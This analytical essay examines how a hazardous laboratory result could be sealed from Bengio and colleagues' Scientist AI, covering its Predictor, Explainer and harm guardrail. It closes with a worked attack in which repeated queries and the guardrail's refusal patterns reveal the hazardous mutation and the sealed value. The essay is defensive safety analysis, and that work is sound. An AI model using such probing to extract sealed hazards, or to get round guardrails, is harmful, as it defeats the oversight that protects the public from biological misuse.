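The inference machine can also influence the world model. A theory usually leaves out many things that affect a measurement, such as the condition of the instrument, so computing the likelihood of the data under that theory means averaging over all of them. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the inference machine could estimate these likelihoods for the world model. An old inference machine would then score theories for the new world model, and its scores could still reflect the 2.6 result. Enough further training without that result should correct the scores, because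 the training objective has a single best solution. If training time is limited, restarting both networks from weights saved before the result arrived is safer.

Other networks could be affected too. To plan research, the 2025 design adds one network that proposes experiments and another that estimates how much an experiment would reveal about competing theories. Both learn from the Scientist AI's samples and probabilities. Bengio and colleagues also consider distilling versions of the Scientist AI for single fields of science. If an experiment generator trained before a removal kept proposing work on one mutation, that would strongly suggest the mutation mattered.

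### The Predictor and its fixed dataset

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues states more exactly where the observations are. Its Predictor, written $Q(y \mid x)$, estimates the probability that a statement $y$ is true given a condition $x$. Training moves it towards

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

where $P_0$ is the prior and $D_n$ is a dataset of $n$ statements that somebody has observed to be true. The dataset stays fixed throughout training. The paper explains that $D_n$ is already encoded in the posterior, so it is not part of the context the system receives at deployment. The Predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which means that its answer depends only on the current query and its weights. If people observe something new later, they may add it to an enlarged dataset for another training run.

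Whenever the dataset changes in the paper, it grows, and neither the main text nor the appendices provide for training on a smaller one. The mathematics doesn't rule this out, though. If $z$ is the hazardous record, $P_0(y \mid x, D_n \setminus z)$ is an equally valid target for a new training run. Retraining could therefore remove $z$ exactly, but it would mean repeating the Predictor's full training.

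Editing the existing weights is harder to reconcile with the paper's safety argument, which requires that training never penalise a Predictor for what its answers would cause. Unlearning methods that train a model to do badly on dangerous questions would introduce that penalty, and the edited Predictor would no longer approximate any posterior. An edit that accurately approximated the posterior without $z$ would avoid both problems. The paper doesn't discuss unlearning, so this is an inference from its requirements.

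Even full retraining may conflict with an assumption of the proposal. Bengio and colleagues assume that the prior and the dataset serve as "purely epistemic inputs", and they exclude adversarially curated datasets. A safety officer who removes a record because it is dangerous is not an adversary, but is still choosing the dataset for its consequences. A few removals under a written rule probably do the argument little harm, but many would make dangerous effects look rarer in the dataset than they are.

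How the paper treats text also affects what an operator has to delete. Before training, software turns every source into one of two kinds of record. A factual observation records a direct measurement, a computed output or a proven statement. A communication act records only that someone made a claim, along with the source, venue and date. The 2.6 might therefore appear once as a measurement and several times as "the laboratory's report stated that the result was 2.6".

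Deleting only the factual record would leave much of the evidence in place. The training procedure must assess whether each recorded claim is true, so a reliable report of a measurement of 2.6 supports nearly the same conclusions as the measurement itself. But each report has a source and date attached, which makes the copies easier to find than they would be in ordinary text. The builders would also have a full list of what the Predictor trained on, because they don't start from a pretrained language model. The guardrail that the 2025 paper proposes as a short-term step lacks this advantage because it is made by fine-tuning an existing language model.

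The 2026 system has a second trained network, the Explainer, which also needs retraining when an observation is removed. Given a query, the Explainer proposes unobserved statements that might be relevant, such as a possible cause. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements. The system can average over several sets of them to improve its answer, and can also show them to the user as an explanation. If an operator retrained the Predictor without the 2.6 but kept the old Explainer, a query about a pathogen with a thousand known mutations might still lead the Explainer to propose "this mutation makes the pathogen much more dangerous" about the mutation that actually does. The Predictor would give the statement a low probability, but a user who saw it would know which mutation to investigate.

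### Putting a new result in the query

The laboratory could instead leave the 2.6 out of $D_n$ and include it in $x$ when needed, so that the operator can remove the result by no longer adding it to queries. An exact posterior gives the same answer either way, as long as the two versions condition on the same information. With the three ordinary results in $D_n$, adding "given that a fourth measurement returned 2.6" to the query raises the chance that the effect exceeds 1 from 3.6% to 18.6%.

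Bengio and colleagues allow something similar for tools such as database searches. Imported documents have to go through the same conversion into records, and then they may enter the Predictor only as conditions in a query. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, but the surrounding software might, because the deployment context can include a history of earlier queries. An operator who wanted to remove a search result would have to delete it from that history too.

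The first limitation is length. The paper considers only queries up to a fixed number of tokens, and in practice it expects a short $y$ and an $x$ made up of conditions joined by "and" and "or". If $x$ could hold 100,000 tokens and each record took 200 with its source and date, $x$ would hold 500 records, which may be enough for one project but not for a whole science.

The paper's accuracy argument covers the kinds of queries users typically ask, but rare queries may still get overconfident answers, according to the paper. A query that combines several unusual findings is likely to be rare. It could also be rejected by a safeguard in the 2025 design, which rejects queries whose conditions have effectively zero probability, because any answer to them would satisfy the training objective. A long list of detailed measurements has a tiny joint probability even if every item is ordinary, so the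 safeguard would need to distinguish detailed conditions from contradictory ones.

There is also a more subtle difference between $x$ and $D_n$. When the Predictor's target conditions on the dataset, it conditions on

$$\bigwedge_{i=1}^{n}\left(X_i = x_i \;\wedge\; v_{x_i} = 1\right).$$

Here $v_{x_i} = 1$ means that the statement $x_i$ is true, and $X_i = x_i$ means that it was selected as the $i$th observation. A statement placed in the query adds only the condition that it is true, not that it was selected as an observation.

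This matters if the laboratory doesn't record everything it measures. Suppose it made ten further measurements after the first three and recorded only the highest, which was 2.6. Conditioning only on the fact that one measurement returned 2.6 gives a posterior mean of 0.6 and an 18.6% chance that the effect exceeds 1. But if the prior includes the laboratory's habit of recording only the highest result, the model can infer that the other nine were lower, and the mean falls to about 0.5 and the chance to about 11%. Putting the result in the query would therefore overstate the hazard.

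Bengio and colleagues mention that the query language could be extended to cover the selection variables, though they don't apply this to removal. A simpler remedy is to include the selection in the statement, as in "the highest of ten measurements was 2.6". No correction is needed if the laboratory decides in advance to record every measurement.

### Three arrangements for new results

The papers fully describe only the first of the following arrangements. The other two are inferences about how a laboratory could use the same Predictor.

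| Where new results go | How to remove one | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| All in $D_n$ | Retrain the Predictor and the Explainer | Every removal needs a full training run |
| General science in $D_n$, new results in $x$ | Leave it out of later queries | Limited room, and possibly less accurate answers |
| In $x$ until reviewed, then in $D_n$ | Leave it out before training, retrain afterwards | Reviewers may miss a hazard |

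If all the observations are in $D_n$, users benefit from all the evidence and each query takes little compute. But sealing a result would require training a second Predictor without it.

If the laboratory keeps new results in $x$, it can seal one by choosing which records to include in each user's context. The model is then trained only on older, general science, such as textbooks and published measurements. The laboratory has to fix the training dataset before the sensitive work begins, because a later dataset could include a report of the result. Even then, the Predictor might infer the result from general science.

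In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues warn that feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into later queries would let it update its knowledge from call to call, and could turn it into an agent. A store of laboratory results that software adds to every query comes close to this, especially if the system also proposes the experiments. The laboratory could reduce this risk by letting only people write to the store and keeping the system's own answers out of it.

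In the third arrangement, new results stay in the query $x$ while people review them, and only those that pass join the enlarged dataset for the next training run. This fits the 2026 design well, because that design already adds observations in batches. Suppose a laboratory produces 1,000 results a year, ten of them hazardous, and reviewers recognise nine of the ten before training. Training then adds one hazardous result a year to the weights instead of ten.

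The reviewers can also measure a result's effect by asking the Predictor a list of dangerous questions with and without the result in $x$. If an answer rises from 3.6% to 18.6%, for example, they inspect the result more closely. Some results are harmless separately but dangerous together, so the reviewers should also test whole batches. All these answers are derived records, so the laboratory has to seal them like the results.

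Once a result has passed and entered $D_n$, it should be removed from $x$. An exact posterior wouldn't change if the query repeated a statement already in the dataset. But if the two copies were worded differently, a network could easily treat them as separate measurements. Counting the 2.6 twice would give a mean of 5.6/6 = 0.93 instead of 0.6.

### When the guardrail needs the result

The Scientist AI is meant to prevent misuse partly by checking its own answers. In the 2026 design, a guardrail asks the Predictor how likely a harmful event $H$ is if the system releases an answer $q$, and how likely it is if the system withholds it. It then calculates

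$$\Delta = \Big[\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{release } q) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{withhold})\Big]_+,$$

where $c$ is the deployment context and $\operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds. The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. If $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$, the system returns "noprediction" instead of the answer.

The same Predictor therefore answers questions and estimates harm. If an operator removes the 2.6 from it, the harm estimates change too. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the dataset contains enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. They don't consider deliberate removal, so this example is an inference from their rule.

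Suppose a user asks how to introduce the mutation into the pathogen, which the Predictor can explain from general biology. The chance of harm is 0.1% if the system withholds the answer. Releasing the answer raises that chance by one percentage point if the effect exceeds 1, and does not change it otherwise. The threshold is 0.5.

| Results behind the harm estimate | Chance that the effect exceeds 1 | $\Delta$ | Decision |
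|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 18.6% | 1.05 | Withhold |
| Without the 2.6 | 3.6% | 0.31 | Release |
| None | 15.9% | 0.95 | Withhold |

Removing the 2.6 result makes the guardrail release the answer, which gives the missing technique to someone who already knows about the hazard from elsewhere. With no results at all, as in the last row, the guardrail would withhold the answer, because the prior leaves a fair chance of a large effect. Removing only the 2.6 result leaves three reassuring results, so the harm estimate is lower than if the laboratory had never studied the mutation. A lower threshold, such as 0.3, would block the answer again, but it would also block answers about every other mutation with a similarly small chance of being dangerous.

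For questions about the effect itself, the guardrail doesn't need the result, because a Predictor without it has nothing to reveal. The guardrail does need the result for questions like this one, where the answer contains no secret but is dangerous because of what the user can combine it with. It also needs the result when it checks something other than the Predictor's own answers. The 2025 paper proposes using it to screen the actions of AI agents and the experiments that the system suggests. An agent that found the mutation in a paper could propose to order the material, and a guardrail without the result might approve.

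The paper's safety theorem wouldn't expose the problem. It defines a Predictor as dangerous if deploying it raises the probability of harm too much, but it takes that probability from the posterior $P_n$. After a removal, the posterior has lost the same evidence as the Predictor, so both underestimate the danger. Using the theorem in practice also requires the guardrail to be adequate when the Predictor matches $P_n$ exactly, which Bengio and colleagues say a builder must check or assume. People who still know about the hazard would have to repeat that check for the smaller dataset.

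Alternatively, the system can give the result only to the guardrail. It computes the user's answer without the 2.6, then adds the 2.6 to the context $c$ for the two harm queries. This requires no extra training if new results are kept in $x$, but requires two Predictors if everything is in $D_n$. A small guardrail model probably wouldn't be enough, since the 2025 paper requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks.

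The Scientist AI proposal seals off the result without erasing it. The laboratory has to keep the result for as long as the guardrail needs it, and anyone who can read the guardrail's queries can read the result.

### What a refusal reveals

Users can see when the system returns "noprediction", and the refusal depends on the sealed result. Suppose an attacker has a list of 1,000 mutations, one of them hazardous, and asks the same technical question about each. The guardrail refuses the hazardous one 95% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The attacker is left with about 11 refused mutations, very probably including the hazardous one.

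A more precise guardrail would reveal more. If it refused only one harmless mutation in a thousand, the list would shrink to about two. If it refused 30% of them, the list would still have about 300 entries, but many legitimate users would get no answer.

An attacker who can vary the question may recover the 2.6 itself. In the example above, releasing the answer added one percentage point to the chance of harm if the effect exceeded 1. Suppose users could describe settings in which the answer adds less, such as a laboratory with stricter controls. A guardrail that used the 2.6 would start refusing once the answer added 0.35 points, rather than 1.8 points without it. Someone who knew the threshold and the background risk could calculate the 18.6% from the 0.35, and then the 2.6 if they had the other three results.

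The released numbers can also leak information about the sealed result. A prediction can influence the event it is about, so sometimes several different predictions would each turn out to be right if released. The 2026 design lets the surrounding software choose the one with the lowest predicted harm. If the software uses the sealed result to make that choice, the number the user receives depends on that result.

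Refusals reveal nothing about the result only if the guardrail would refuse the same queries without the result, in which case it doesn't need the result. A laboratory could do this by refusing a whole category, such as every question about introducing mutations into this pathogen. The refusals would then show only that the category is sensitive, which outsiders probably know already, but harmless questions in that category would be refused too. Replacing refusals with false answers would hide them better but would defeat the purpose of an honest Predictor.

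Fornasiere and colleagues plan to restrict access to the system. They suggest a public version might allow only factual questions, and none about what a person or other agent would do. A second instance of the Scientist AI would filter out queries likely to cause serious harm. These limits would make some kinds of probing harder, but a list of 1,000 factual questions would still be allowed, and users would still see the filter's refusals. The software around the Predictor would have to detect patterns across queries, because the Predictor keeps no record of earlier ones.

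The leak is much easier to prevent when outsiders never see the decisions. If the guardrail screens experiments inside the laboratory and reports its refusals only to the biosafety staff, who are allowed to read the 2.6 anyway, the refusals reveal nothing new to them. The laboratory would still have to keep other researchers from noticing which experiments never go ahead.
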